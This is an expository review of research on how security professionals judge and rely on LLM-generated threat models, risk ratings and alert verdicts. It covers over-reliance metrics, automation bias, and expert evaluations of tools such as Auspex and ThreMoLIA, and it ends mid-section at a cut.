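# How CISOs and security engineers judge security assessments generated by language models

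## What security assessments are and how trust in them is measured

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns patterns from text and produces new text on request. Security teams use LLMs to draft documents that experienced staff once wrote, such as a list of ways an attacker could get into a new product or an account of a break-in. These documents are security assessments, which are written judgements about threats, risk, severity or an incident, and somebody has to act on them.

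The reader responsible for the result is often the chief information security officer (CISO), the executive accountable for an organisation's security. Security engineers review designs and fix weaknesses. A security operations centre (SOC) monitors an organisation's systems, and its analysts investigate alerts. Any of these people may have to decide whether to accept, correct or reject a model's draft. How well they decide depends partly on the draft and partly on the reader, so researchers need separate measures for each.

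### Five kinds of assessment

| Assessment | What it contains | Who reads it | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | A structured account of what could go wrong in a system, who could cause it and what would prevent it | Engineers and architects who design the system | A missing threat leaves a product undefended; an unrealistic one wastes engineering time |
| Risk rating | A score or label for how likely and how harmful an event is | CISOs, risk managers and the executives who set budgets | Money and staff go to the wrong problem |
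| Incident summary | What happened, when, to which systems, and what responders did | Responders, managers, sometimes lawyers and regulators | A wrong time or system name misdirects the response or enters the official record |
| Alert verdict | A judgement that an alert is malicious or harmless | SOC analysts | A missed attack continues; a false alarm uses up an investigation |
| Vulnerability report | A claim that a piece of software has a specific weakness, usually with steps to reproduce it | Software maintainers and security engineers | A false report costs hours of checking; dismissing a true one leaves the weakness open |

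The two possible mistakes in an alert verdict rarely cost the same. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) gives a rule that accounts for the difference. If an alert has probability p of being a real attack, the expected cost of closing it is p times the cost of a missed attack, and the expected cost of escalating it is (1 − p) times the cost of investigating a false alarm. The two are equal when p is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of both costs. If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the break-even point is 1/11, so an analyst should escalate any alert with more than about a 9% chance of being real. Chowdhury and Tanvir tested the rule in a simulation without human analysts, but the arithmetic matters for any study of trust. An analyst may fully believe a model that marked an alert "harmless, 85% sure"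 and still be right to reopen it, because that verdict leaves a 15% chance of an attack.

### Five qualities that readers can confuse

In a hypothetical case, a forgotten firewall rule leaves a payroll server open to anyone on the internet. An engineer asks a model to assess the server. The report is fluent and uses the right product names, but it concludes that nobody can reach the server from the internet, so the risk is low. The engineer runs the request ten times and gets "low" every time.

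The report is credible, meaning that a reader finds it believable before checking it against the facts. It is also consistent, meaning that the same case gets the same judgement across runs and the document doesn't contradict itself. Consistency can also refer to agreement between different models or human assessors. But the report is not correct, because its central statement about the system is false. Agreement across runs adds no evidence for that statement if every run makes the same mistake.

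A report is complete if it includes everything its reader needs for the decision. One that never mentions that the server holds employees' bank details is incomplete, even if every sentence in it is true. Verifiability is how easily a reader can confirm a claim without redoing the work behind it. An engineer can check a claim in a minute if the report quotes the firewall rule it relies on, but has to scan the network again if the report states only the conclusion. A hallucination is a statement the model invented with nothing in its source material to support it, such as a made-up firewall rule.

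Credibility is the easiest quality for an LLM to produce. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that confident, fluent prose leads people to mistake polish for reliability, and that models state invented facts in the same tone as real ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to an AI system more as its output becomes harder to check. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, summarise related experiments in which explanations made people less likely to accept wrong output when checking it was easier than solving the problem alone. In other experiments, explanations made people more likely to accept wrong output.

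### Precision and recall

For assessments that sort items into two groups, such as alert verdicts, researchers measure correctness with precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged items that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious items that the tool flags. Both need a ground truth, the answer that a study treats as correct.

In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 emails, 100 are malicious. A tool flags 120 emails, and 90 of those are malicious. Its precision is 90/120, or 75%, and its recall is 90/100, or 90%. The 30 harmless emails it flagged are false positives, and the 10 malicious ones it passed are false negatives. Its accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 96%. But a tool that labels every email harmless would have 90% accuracy and 0% recall. Because attacks are rare, accuracy alone is a poor measure of a security tool. Some studies combine precision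 and recall in the F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum (here 0.82).

Low precision can also lead people to ignore a tool, including its correct warnings. Liu and Gao note that developers cite false positives as a main reason for not using static analysers, programs that search code for defects without running it.

### Trust is a belief, reliance is an action

Trust is a person's belief that an assessment or its source is dependable. Reliance is whether the person accepts, edits or ignores the assessment. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on AI at the right moments. Trust and reliance can easily differ. An analyst with 400 alerts in the queue may doubt a tool and follow it anyway, while another may think highly of the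 tool and still check each verdict because company rules require it.

Calibration is how closely a person's belief about a source's reliability matches its actual reliability. If a tool is right 80% of the time, someone who thinks it is right 95% of the time trusts it too much, and someone who guesses 60% trusts it too little. Engineers also use the word for a model's confidence scores. Of the alerts that a well-calibrated model rates as 70% likely to be malicious, about 70% are malicious. Users can still trust a tool too much or too little when its scores are well calibrated.

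Good calibration is not enough for good decisions, though. A person may know that a tool errs one time in five and have no idea which fifth to reject. What matters in practice is telling right outputs from wrong ones, case by case, and two conditional probabilities capture this:

- Over-reliance = P(accept | output wrong)
- Under-reliance = P(reject | output right)

The vertical bar means "given that". Over-reliance is therefore the share of wrong outputs that a person accepts, and under-reliance is the share of right outputs that a person rejects.

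In an invented example, a tool gives 100 verdicts, of which 80 are right. An analyst accepts 76 of the 80 right verdicts and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. The acceptance rate is 88%, under-reliance is 4/80, or 5%, and over-reliance is 12/20, or 60%. Since each verdict is either "malicious" or "harmless", rejecting a wrong verdict gives the correct answer. The analyst therefore makes 76 + 8 = 84 correct decisions, compared with 80 if they had accepted every verdict without reading it.

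The acceptance rate shows almost none of this. An analyst who also accepted 88 verdicts could finish with anywhere from 68% correct, by choosing which to accept as badly as possible, to 92%, by choosing perfectly. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which an AI system is right two-thirds of the time and a person follows it two-thirds of the time. The final accuracy can be anything from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which recommendations the person overrides. So if a vendor says that analysts accept nine in ten of its product's verdicts, those analysts could be using the product carefully or carelessly.

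### The same behaviour under different formulas

An analyst who accepts a wrong verdict from an AI tool might have reached the same verdict alone, in which case the tool did not cause the error. To measure the tool's influence, many experiments therefore ask people for a first answer, show them the AI system's advice and let them revise. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the cases where the person and the AI first disagree into four outcomes: a person who was right can keep their answer or switch to the AI's wrong one, and a person who was wrong can switch to the AI's right answer or keep their own. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance only for disagreements, because when the person and the AI agree, there is no way to tell whose judgement the person followed.

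Researchers divide by different totals when they calculate how often wrong advice misleads people. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) takes the wrong recommendations that users first disagreed with and measures how often users switched to them. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in which pathology experts estimated a percentage from tissue samples, divides by every assessment made with AI support. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of those 560 assessments, or about 7%. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, reports that the AI misled teams in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out correct.

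Adding the analyst's first answers to the invented example shows how much the choice matters. On the 20 wrong verdicts, the analyst's first answer was right 16 times, but the analyst switched to the wrong verdict in 8 of those cases. On the 80 right verdicts, the analyst first disagreed 14 times and switched to the right verdict in 10 of those cases.

| What the formula divides | Calculation | Result |
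|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs accepted, by all wrong outputs | 12/20 | 60% |
| Right first answers abandoned, by wrong outputs with initial disagreement (*Adjust for Trust*) | 8/16 | 50% |
| Right first answers abandoned, by all initial disagreements (Raees and Papangelis, appendix) | 8/30 | 27% |
| Right first answers abandoned, by all right first answers (*AI, Take the Wheel*) | 8/82 | 10% |
| Right first answers abandoned, by all outputs (*Stuck on Suggestions*) | 8/100 | 8% |

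The over-reliance figure for one analyst's afternoon of work can fall anywhere between 8% and 60%, depending on how it is calculated. The pathology result also looks different when calculated another way. The experts changed their minds towards the AI's advice only 67 times, and 38 of those changes were for the worse.

Researchers measure over-reliance more often than under-reliance. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 13 measured over-reliance and 8 measured under-reliance. Yet in *AI, Take the Wheel*, teams missed 3.9% of the chances for AI to help them, while AI misled them in 1.7% of cases, though the two percentages are of different totals. When one AI system happened to confirm a team's wrong answer, under-reliance rose to 64.5%.

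### Why a study needs people without the tool

In the extended example, the analyst starts with 82 right answers and ends with 84. After seeing the tool's output, the analyst corrects 10 wrong answers and changes 8 right answers to wrong ones. A researcher who didn't have the analyst's first answers would see only 12 accepted errors and might blame the tool for all of them, although the analyst would have made 4 of them anyway.

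One way to find that baseline is to ask people for their own answer before they see the AI's, but this changes the behaviour under study. Experiments that Liu and Gao summarise found that people over-rely on AI less when they must decide before seeing its recommendation. Analysts in a SOC usually see the alert and the verdict together, so a two-step experiment may make them look more careful than they are. The alternative is a control group that does the same task without AI. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) reports that analysts missed 46% of malicious emails that carried a false "harmless" verdict, while a control group missed 17% of the same kind of email. The effect of the false verdict is the difference, 29 percentage points.

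### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the definition by Mosier and colleagues, who describe it as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, e.g. by closing an alert about a real attack because the tool labeled it harmless. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, e.g. by reviewing a generated threat model and overlooking a threat it leaves out.

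The psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues studied both errors in a simulated cockpit for NASA. In *Automation*, they describe how 80 students tracked a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six out of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, compared with 0.18 for students who never had it. On six other occasions, the aid made a recommendation that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average.

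The students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for those without it. They also underestimated the aid, believing that it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. Although they trusted it too little, they still followed most of its wrong instructions, which is a good reason not to infer reliance from a trust score.

The same mixture of help and harm appears in medicine. In the experiment in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct alerts from prescribing software cut prescribing errors by 58.8% compared with no alerts, and incorrect alerts raised them by 86.6%. Whether such a tool helps overall depends on how often it is wrong.

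How far automation bias affects experts at their own work is less settled. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found nine studies with evidence of it and four without. All four without it had tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs, while most of the nine had used paid online workers or tasks outside the participants' normal work. The review suggests that people with no stake in a task do not bother to check, which would make the bias less of a concern for security teams. However, there is strong evidence that experts can show it in their own work too. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly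 fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that the size of the effect appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome. They cite an experiment with 2,784 participants, who corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when correcting took extra effort. Time pressure is constant in SOC work. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, wrong advice overturned correct judgements about as often with time pressure as without it, but the resulting errors were larger under time pressure.

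### Five ways to study readers

Interviews are the best way to learn why people trust or distrust an assessment. A CISO can explain which detail in a report caused suspicion, or why a correct assessment was useless to the board, and may raise a problem no researcher thought to ask about. But interviewees describe what they remember doing, and a dozen of them are too few to establish how common a behavior or opinion is. Interviews also cannot measure an over-reliance rate, because people cannot report errors they did not notice.

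A trust questionnaire records people's trust as numbers, so researchers can compare hundreds of people, or the same people before and after a change. It measures calibration only if the researchers also know how accurate the tool is and the questions ask people to estimate that accuracy. A rating such as 5 out of 7 for "I trust this system" doesn't measure calibration, because there is no correct rating to compare it with.

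In a side-by-side comparison, readers see two assessments of the same case, ideally without knowing which one a person wrote, and say which is better. This controls for the difficulty of the case and works well for judging clarity or usefulness. The result is only relative, so the preferred text may still be bad. Readers who don't have the underlying evidence are judging credibility, and they may prefer a smooth summary with a wrong date to a clumsy one that gets the date right.

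Records of edits come from real work rather than experiments. They suit long documents, for which "accept" and "reject" are too crude, since an analyst may keep a summary's timeline, rewrite its conclusion and delete one recommendation. Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring the distance between the draft and the final version, or comparing their meaning sentence by sentence. However, these records don't show why an analyst kept or changed a passage. The analyst may have checked and approved an unchanged paragraph or never read it, and may have heavily edited a correct one because it was badly phrased. Without a ground truth, the records show how much people relied on a draft but not whether they should have.

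A trial with planted errors supplies that ground truth. The researcher inserts mistakes at known places and counts how many participants fail to catch, which measures over-reliance directly. If the researcher also randomly assigns participants to work with or without the tool, comparing the groups shows the tool's effect. These trials are artificial, because the researcher chooses how often the tool errs and how obvious the errors are, and both choices affect the result. Dratsch and colleagues made their first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, so they measured responses to that sequence rather than to a product in daily use. Planted errors are also easiest to score in short verdicts, because even experts may disagree about what counts as a mistake in a ten-page threat model.

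## A complete AI-written risk assessment read by twelve experts

A cybersecurity risk assessment for a new machine can run to hundreds of pages. It describes what needs protecting, who might attack it and how, how likely each attack is, and how much damage it would do. Gültekin, Lilja and colleagues used a language model to write one for a forestry worksite and asked twelve experts to read it (*Leveraging Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment*, 2025). None of them rated the document trustworthy, but ten said they would use the tool in their own work.

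The worksite is a test scenario in AGRARSENSE, an EU research project with 52 partners. A self-driving shuttle carries logs, a drone scans for obstacles, and people drive some of the other machines. An attacker who took control of the shuttle could injure somebody. The twelve readers worked in safety, cybersecurity or both, and had 2 to 30 years' experience, averaging more than 15. Gultekin and Lilja (2024) report in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment of Autonomous Forestry Machines*, the master's thesis behind the paper, that eleven of them worked at RISE, a Swedish state research institute. RISE was a partner in AGRARSENSE and employed two of the paper's authors. The twelfth reader worked at Komatsu, which makes forestry machines.

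### How the researchers made the document

The researchers chose Llama 2 7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023, because they could run it on their own computer and keep confidential project data there. They first tried a version ten times larger, but the computer didn't have enough memory. To give the model knowledge of the project, they used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents for passages related to a question and adds them to the prompt. The collection held 33 PDF files according to the paper and 45 according to the thesis, including project descriptions, a risk assessment from the railway industry and entries from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques.

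Three experts who saw an early version said its output was too general and should follow a recognised standard. The researchers knew of no cybersecurity standard for autonomous forestry machines, so they adopted IEC 62443, which covers industrial automation and control systems. They also told the model to explain its reasoning in detail.

The researchers wrote a separate prompt for each part of the document, ran each prompt at least five times and chose one of the outputs. They then added headings and tables by hand. The document listed assets, threat actors, likelihoods and initial risk levels, and included two attack trees, which break an attacker's goal down into the steps that lead to it. It covered only the early steps of the standard.

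In the summer of 2024, each expert discussed the document in an interview of 39 to 79 minutes and then spent about ten minutes questioning the model directly. Together they entered 65 prompts, 23 of which reworded an earlier one. Afterwards they filled in a short survey.

### Why nobody rated it trustworthy

| Judgement | Experts (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Rated the document trustworthy (survey) | 0 |
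| Said they would not trust it | 6 |
| Found parts inaccurate | 8 |
| Found information missing | 9 |
| Found parts too generic | 5 |
| Found the threat actors, asset descriptions and attack scenarios correct | 7 |
| Found it useful and relevant overall | 6 |
| Wanted the model to critique existing assessments | 9 |
| Would use the tool in their work (survey) | 10 |

Most of these figures count the people who raised a point in an interview. Six experts said they would not trust the document, but that doesn't mean the other six would. The same person could also praise one part and find mistakes in another.

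One cause of distrust was that the model's list of primary assets mixed functions, use cases and hardware. Under IEC 62443, as the researchers applied it, primary assets are a system's core functions, such as navigation, and secondary assets are the components that make those functions possible. Later steps of an assessment attach threats and risk levels to the assets, so an assessor may count the same loss twice if "drone" and "navigation" are both on the list. A specialist who knows the definitions can easily spot this mistake.

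The document also scored damage potential and risk level, but the reasoning behind the scores was often missing or made no sense to the readers. "I cannot understand the justification for these numbers," one said. A score without reasoning is almost impossible to verify. The model had been instructed to explain its reasoning but often failed to.

Other errors were in the security argument. In one passage, the model wrote that an attack that floods a network with traffic could lead to unforeseen access. One expert called this illogical, since overloading a network does not let anyone in. Another expert found mentions of railways where the text should have been about forestry, probably because the model had copied from the railway example in its document collection.

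The experts who found information missing wanted a description and diagram of the system, details of its hardware and a named owner for each asset. One noticed that the base station and the 5G network were missing. The researchers may have caused some of these gaps, since they wrote the prompts and limited the document to the early steps. It is harder to attribute the generic content that experts complained about to those choices. The model listed assets such as "Software Component", which could belong to any system, and one attack tree began with unauthorised users instead of a particular kind of attacker. The model also tied each threat to a single machine, although the machines depend on one another and one attack could affect several. But one expert with 30 years' experience thought the generality could be useful because "you may miss the obvious things as well".

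### Why ten of the twelve would still use the tool

The experts answered separate survey questions about whether the finished document was dependable and whether they would use such a tool at work. Someone can answer no to the first and yes to the second if they have a use in mind that doesn't require the whole document to be right.

Nine of the twelve experts wanted the model to criticise their own assessments, for example by pointing out a threat they had overlooked or a weakness in their planned protections. Four liked the idea of using it as a sparring partner for brainstorming. In the thesis, which counts opinions slightly differently, ten of the twelve spoke positively about using the model as an evaluator and none spoke negatively. Those who saw a use for generated assessments mostly wanted a first draft to build on or something to compare with their own work.

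Mistakes do much less harm in these roles. Suppose an engineer has listed 40 threats and the model suggests ten more, of which only three are real. The engineer knows the machine, so they reject the seven bad suggestions in a few minutes and end up with 43 threats. A finished assessment in which seven out of ten entries were wrong would be useless. Three of the experts pointed out that checking a generated document for inaccuracies would create extra work.

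This explanation depends on the reader being able to recognise a bad suggestion. One expert warned that if a non-specialist "blindly trusts what it gives, then it's dangerous". This is a problem for the study's case for the tool, because Gültekin and colleagues begin with the shortage of security experts and the software engineers who have to do this work without them. Since the twelve readers were experts, their willingness to use the tool is weak evidence that it would be safe in a team with no specialist.

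If the model finds nothing to add, an engineer may also wrongly conclude that the assessment is complete, which would be an error of omission. Participants said that a check by the model could increase their confidence in their own work. The researchers had shown them an example of the model's comments on existing railway and shipping assessments, but had not measured how many real gaps it would find, for instance by removing known threats from an assessment and counting how many the model identified.

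Research outside security suggests that stronger models can be useful critics and still make many mistakes. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. The AI reviewers raised more significant points than human reviewers, but their points were less often correct. The scientists judged GPT-5.2 at least as good as the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. *Privy* (2025) studied a tool for assessing privacy risks that is closer to the forestry experts' idea of a sparring partner. Help from a language model improved the quality of practitioners' assessments, and one participant thought of another way a product could go wrong after reading the model's examples. Participants still worried about relying on the model too much.

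### What the study cannot show

Eleven of the twelve experts worked for one institute, so the sample was far from random. Even if it had been random, ten positive answers out of twelve would be compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 52% to 98%, and the true figure for rating the document trustworthy, which none of the twelve did, could be as high as 26%.

The experts may have been more suspicious because they knew that a language model had written the text, but also more polite because they were giving their opinions to the people who had built the tool. They had no human-written assessment of the same worksite to compare the text with, and the nine who found something missing might have said the same of a colleague's draft. The researchers had no agreed list of the document's errors, so the study can't show whether the experts missed any or rejected anything that was correct.

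The experts read one output chosen from at least five runs, so they couldn't see how the runs varied. The paper and the thesis both say that the researchers selected the most representative response, but elsewhere the thesis says that they selected the best outputs "based on our knowledge". If they chose the best, the experts read a better document than an ordinary user would get. Even a typical output can hide serious mistakes. If one turned up in two runs out of five, a typical output might well leave it out, but an engineer who ran the prompt once would have about a 40% chance of getting it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), in which an AI tool for hazard analysis examined itself, includes among its hazards an engineer relying too heavily on a single run that the tool presents as stable.

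Llama 2 7B was a small model even in 2024, and the thesis named a newer one of similar size that did better on benchmarks. Some of the faults, such as poor arithmetic, may reflect the limits of that model more than those of language models in general.

### Newer systems, familiar complaints

*From Incomplete Architecture to Quantified Risk* (Huang, Poskitt and Shar, 2026) tested a more capable model, Mistral Medium 3.1, in a tool called ASTRAL. ASTRAL takes a diagram of an industrial system and produces a description of the system, a list of threats, possible attack paths and a risk score. Fourteen practitioners, six of them CISOs, tried the tool and rated it on a scale of 1 to 5. Its usefulness averaged 4.64, and the trustworthiness and reliability of its output averaged 4.00, the lowest of the four average ratings.

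These responses were much more favorable than those to the forestry document, but the two results are hard to compare. The participants who tried this tool came from the first author's professional network, and each had a guided demonstration first. The survey measured their opinions, and nobody checked how accurate or complete the output was.

Their complaints resembled those of the forestry experts. When the diagram matched the real system poorly, the analysis became general and less useful. One participant wanted real cases to justify each threat and risk score, even though ASTRAL calculates its scores with an explicit probability model. Some noticed inconsistent results. Others wanted to correct the tool's assumptions about how easy an attack would be or how much harm it would do.

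*An Agentic Multi-Agent Architecture for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI-written assessment with human ones. The system divides the work among six AI agents, which share their notes and use a model trained on security material. It assessed a 15-person health data company in under 15 minutes. Three certified practitioners independently assessed the same company, taking about two days each, and then rated the system's report. They gave it an average of 4.2 out of 5 for clarity and 4.0 for how easily the company could act on it. Their main complaint was that the proposed timetable was too optimistic for a company with no IT staff and no security budget.

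Gupta and colleagues report that the system's severity ratings matched the practitioners' in 18 of 21 comparisons and that it found 12 of the 13 risks they had identified. Both figures should be read with caution. The 21 comparisons pair seven risks with three practitioners, but according to the paper, the practitioners had identified the risk in only 17 of those pairs. The paper also counts one missed risk but describes two, an unprotected server room and a faulty configuration. Neither would show up in the questionnaire the system worked from.

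The practitioners never saw some of the worst errors. The model cited seven security controls that do not exist in the frameworks it named, but an automatic check against the frameworks' text caught them. An earlier version, written entirely by a single model, contradicted itself between sections. Gupta and colleagues say one false citation is enough to make a practitioner distrust a whole report, so the check probably helped the ratings. They also gave a general-purpose model, Mistral-7B, profiles of five invented organisations, including a healthcare company and a manufacturer. It listed "Unauthorized Access" and a data breach or leak among the top threats for all five. The specialised model gave more specific answers, but they varied more from run to run.

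Unlike the other two studies, *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used one of the strongest models available in 2026, but it covers car safety instead of cybersecurity. It tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on cases from a set of 3,000 hazard assessments by certified engineers. All the cases concern a car that accelerates or applies force when it shouldn't. The assessor describes what could happen and rates how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well people could avoid the harm. A fixed table turns the three ratings into a safety level.

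The models were very good at naming who was at risk but much worse at explaining how the fault would lead to an accident in the particular situation. None scored above 0.20 out of 1 for these explanations. They often left out details of the scenario that affected the danger, which resembles the forestry experts' complaint about generic content. The models also rated risk poorly. Their best F1 score for the safety level was 0.261, averaged so that rare levels counted as much as common ones.

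Wu and colleagues also tested written reasoning, which the forestry experts had asked for. When the models had to write out their reasoning before answering, their risk ratings generally got worse. Of the hazards that needed special safety measures, the models wrongly rated 41.0% as needing only ordinary quality control, the lowest category, compared with 14.9% without written reasoning. Written reasoning might still help an engineer notice a wrong rating, but the experiment scored only the models' answers, and no engineers used them.

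## AI-generated threat models: realistic, correct or useful

A threat model is mostly a list of threats, so a reader can judge each one separately. At JPMorgan Chase, eight experts rated 58% of 246 AI-generated threats as realistic. But a threat can sound realistic and still be impossible in the system under review, and rating the listed threats doesn't show whether others are missing.

### From a diagram to a list of threats

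Threat modelling usually starts with a data flow diagram, which has four kinds of element. External entities, such as users, sit outside the system. Processes act on data, data stores keep it, and data flows connect the other three. An analyst then checks the elements against STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat that Microsoft staff introduced in 1999. The examples here follow *I'm Getting Information that I Can Act on Now* (Jawad, Assal and Jaskolka, 2024).

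| Letter | Threat | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S | Spoofing | An attacker logs in with someone else's password |
| T | Tampering | An attacker changes records in a database |
| R | Repudiation | A user denies an action, and no log exists to prove it |
| I | Information disclosure | An outsider reads health records |
| D | Denial of service | An attacker overloads a web server |
| E | Elevation of privilege | An ordinary user gains administrator rights |

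Which threats apply depends on the type of element. In the version that Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues present in *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, analysts check a process against all six threats, an external entity against two, and a data flow or data store against three. A diagram with six processes, three data stores, one external entity and 16 data flows therefore produces 36 + 9 + 2 + 48 = 95 candidate threats, and someone has to decide which of them matter.

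Conventional software applies these rules mechanically and writes entries such as "User can be spoofed". An LLM can also use knowledge of the technology. For a phone that unlocks by face recognition, Verreydt and colleagues show an LLM-written threat in which an attacker holds up a good photograph or video of the owner.

Auspex, a tool built at JPMorgan Chase, produces its list in several steps, which Crossman, Plummer and colleagues (2025) describe in *Auspex*:

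1. An LLM turns an architecture diagram into a written description of the components, entry points, data flows and security boundaries.
2. The LLM condenses the description, picks out the most important features and lists the components to examine.
3. The user chooses a role for the LLM, such as cloud security analyst, and the LLM writes threat scenarios for the listed components.
4. Two further prompts assign each scenario its STRIDE categories and state whether it affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data.

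The bank's threat modellers supplied the knowledge in the prompts, most of which the bank keeps secret. Users can read and edit the text after each step, which is important because each step builds on the one before. If the first description leaves out a backup server, the later steps are unlikely to produce any threats to it.

LLMs can also invent details of a system's architecture. *Threat Modeling with LLMs*, a blog post about unpublished research at Carnegie Mellon University, reports that this happened when models had only a short system description. The researcher built a tool that interviewed the developer first and asked a person to confirm the answers. On one sample application, the tool found 86% of the general threats in the answer key, compared with 43% for an open-source tool called STRIDE GPT, but the researcher considers the sample too small to mean anything. The post also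 predicts that newer AI agents will make such interviews unnecessary by reading the source code themselves.

### Eight experts and 246 threats

Crossman and colleagues tested Auspex with GPT-4 Turbo on eight real banking systems. Eight of the bank's threat modelling experts volunteered, and each judged the output for a system they had already modelled by hand. They knew the systems far better than an outside reviewer would, but they were also judging their own employer's tool.

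The experts first rated each threat model as a whole. They agreed that the scenarios were clear, and most agreed that Auspex improved the work when a human expert used it. They then reviewed the 28 to 35 scenarios for each system, saying how far they agreed that each one was a realistic threat and whether it was a false positive, meaning a threat that was not real or not possible.

| "This is a realistic threat" | Scenarios | Also called false positives |
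|---|---|---|
| Agree or strongly agree | 142 | 16 |
| Neutral | 31 | 3 |
| Disagree or strongly disagree | 73 | 66 |
| Total | 246 | 85 |

The experts rated 58% of the scenarios realistic and called 35% false positives. They put 16 scenarios in both groups, possibly because the attack happens elsewhere but the bank already has a protection that rules it out. That left only 126 scenarios, or 51%, that were realistic and not false positives. Six of the eight experts found their scenarios realistic overall. The worst ratings were for a shared platform, whereas Auspex was designed for single applications.

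The experts could also correct the category labels. Crossman and colleagues measured the corrections with Hamming loss, the share of yes-or-no label decisions on which two sets of labels differ. For one system, the loss for the STRIDE labels was 0.23, so the expert changed about 1.4 of the six labels per scenario. For the other seven systems, the loss was exactly 0.

Crossman and colleagues conclude that the experts saw little need for changes. Those seven systems had more than 200 scenarios with nine possible labels each, so the seven experts left about 1,900 label decisions unchanged, including those on scenarios they had rejected as false. The labels may all have been right, but it is at least as likely that the experts saw little point in correcting labels that were already filled in. Comparing Auspex's labels with ones the experts had chosen before seeing its answers would have given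 much stronger evidence of correctness.

### Threats missing from the list

The false-positive ratings give Auspex a precision of about 65%, with the experts' opinions as the ground truth. They don't measure recall, so Auspex could have missed the most dangerous threat to each of the eight systems and still received the same ratings.

Each expert had already written a threat model by hand, but the researchers decided not to use these threat models as an answer key because the experts' methods were not standardised. This objection is reasonable, since two experts may describe the same weakness at different levels of detail, and either may overlook something that the tool finds.

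Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, avoided the problem by using software with known flaws. They chose two applications deliberately left insecure for training and testing, a cloud application with seven known vulnerabilities and a banking application with 63. They gave the applications' diagrams and descriptions to their own LLM tool, ThreMoLIA, and to Microsoft's conventional Threat Modeling Tool. An expert then checked whether any threat on each resulting list described a known vulnerability or the condition that made it exploitable.

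| Tool and input | Banking application (63 vulnerabilities) |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's tool | 35 (56%) |
| ThreMoLIA, diagram only | 46 (73%) |
| ThreMoLIA, some documentation added | 54 (86%) |
| ThreMoLIA, more documentation added | 52 (83%) |
| ThreMoLIA, last two results merged | 58 (92%) |

ThreMoLIA, which used GPT-5, also covered all seven vulnerabilities in the cloud application, while Microsoft's tool covered four. Ten of the banking application vulnerabilities that Microsoft's tool missed were in the AI customer support feature.

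If the merged result simply pooled the two lists, the version with more documentation found four vulnerabilities that the other missed, but it missed six that the other found. An engineer who read only one list would have had no sign that any were missing. The comparison with Microsoft's tool also favors ThreMoLIA somewhat, because Microsoft's tool was run only once.

Adamov and colleagues did not count false positives, so their study would not have penalized a very long list of threats. They correctly argue that a threat can be valid even if the application has no matching vulnerability, but someone still has to read every threat on the list. They also developed one of the two tools. The applications may have been in GPT-5's training data, although the researchers changed the names to reduce that risk.

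LLM tools did much worse when their output was scored against threats identified by people. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six LLM tools with the work of novices and experts on two systems that use biometric login. The generated threats somewhat resembled the human ones, but the tools performed poorly overall, especially at finding the threats that experts had found. The two studies used different systems, tools and scoring methods, so their results don't contradict each other. A tool may be good at finding the well-known kinds of flaw that training applications contain and still miss what an expert would notice in an unusual design.

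### Sorting real threats from bogus ones

After a list of threats has been drawn up, someone has to decide which ones are real. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024) describes an experiment to test whether an LLM helps with that decision. The paper is a registered report, which sets out the method before the main data collection, and it includes a pilot with 41 master's students in computer science.

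After four and a half hours of training, each student read about two common software tasks, updating a code repository on GitHub and deploying software on Kubernetes. Each task came with five real threats and five bogus ones that the researchers had written. The students marked the threats they thought were real. Some had a data flow diagram, some had to consult GPT-3.5 Turbo, some had both and some had neither. The last column of the table adds the real threats that students accepted to the bogus ones they rejected.

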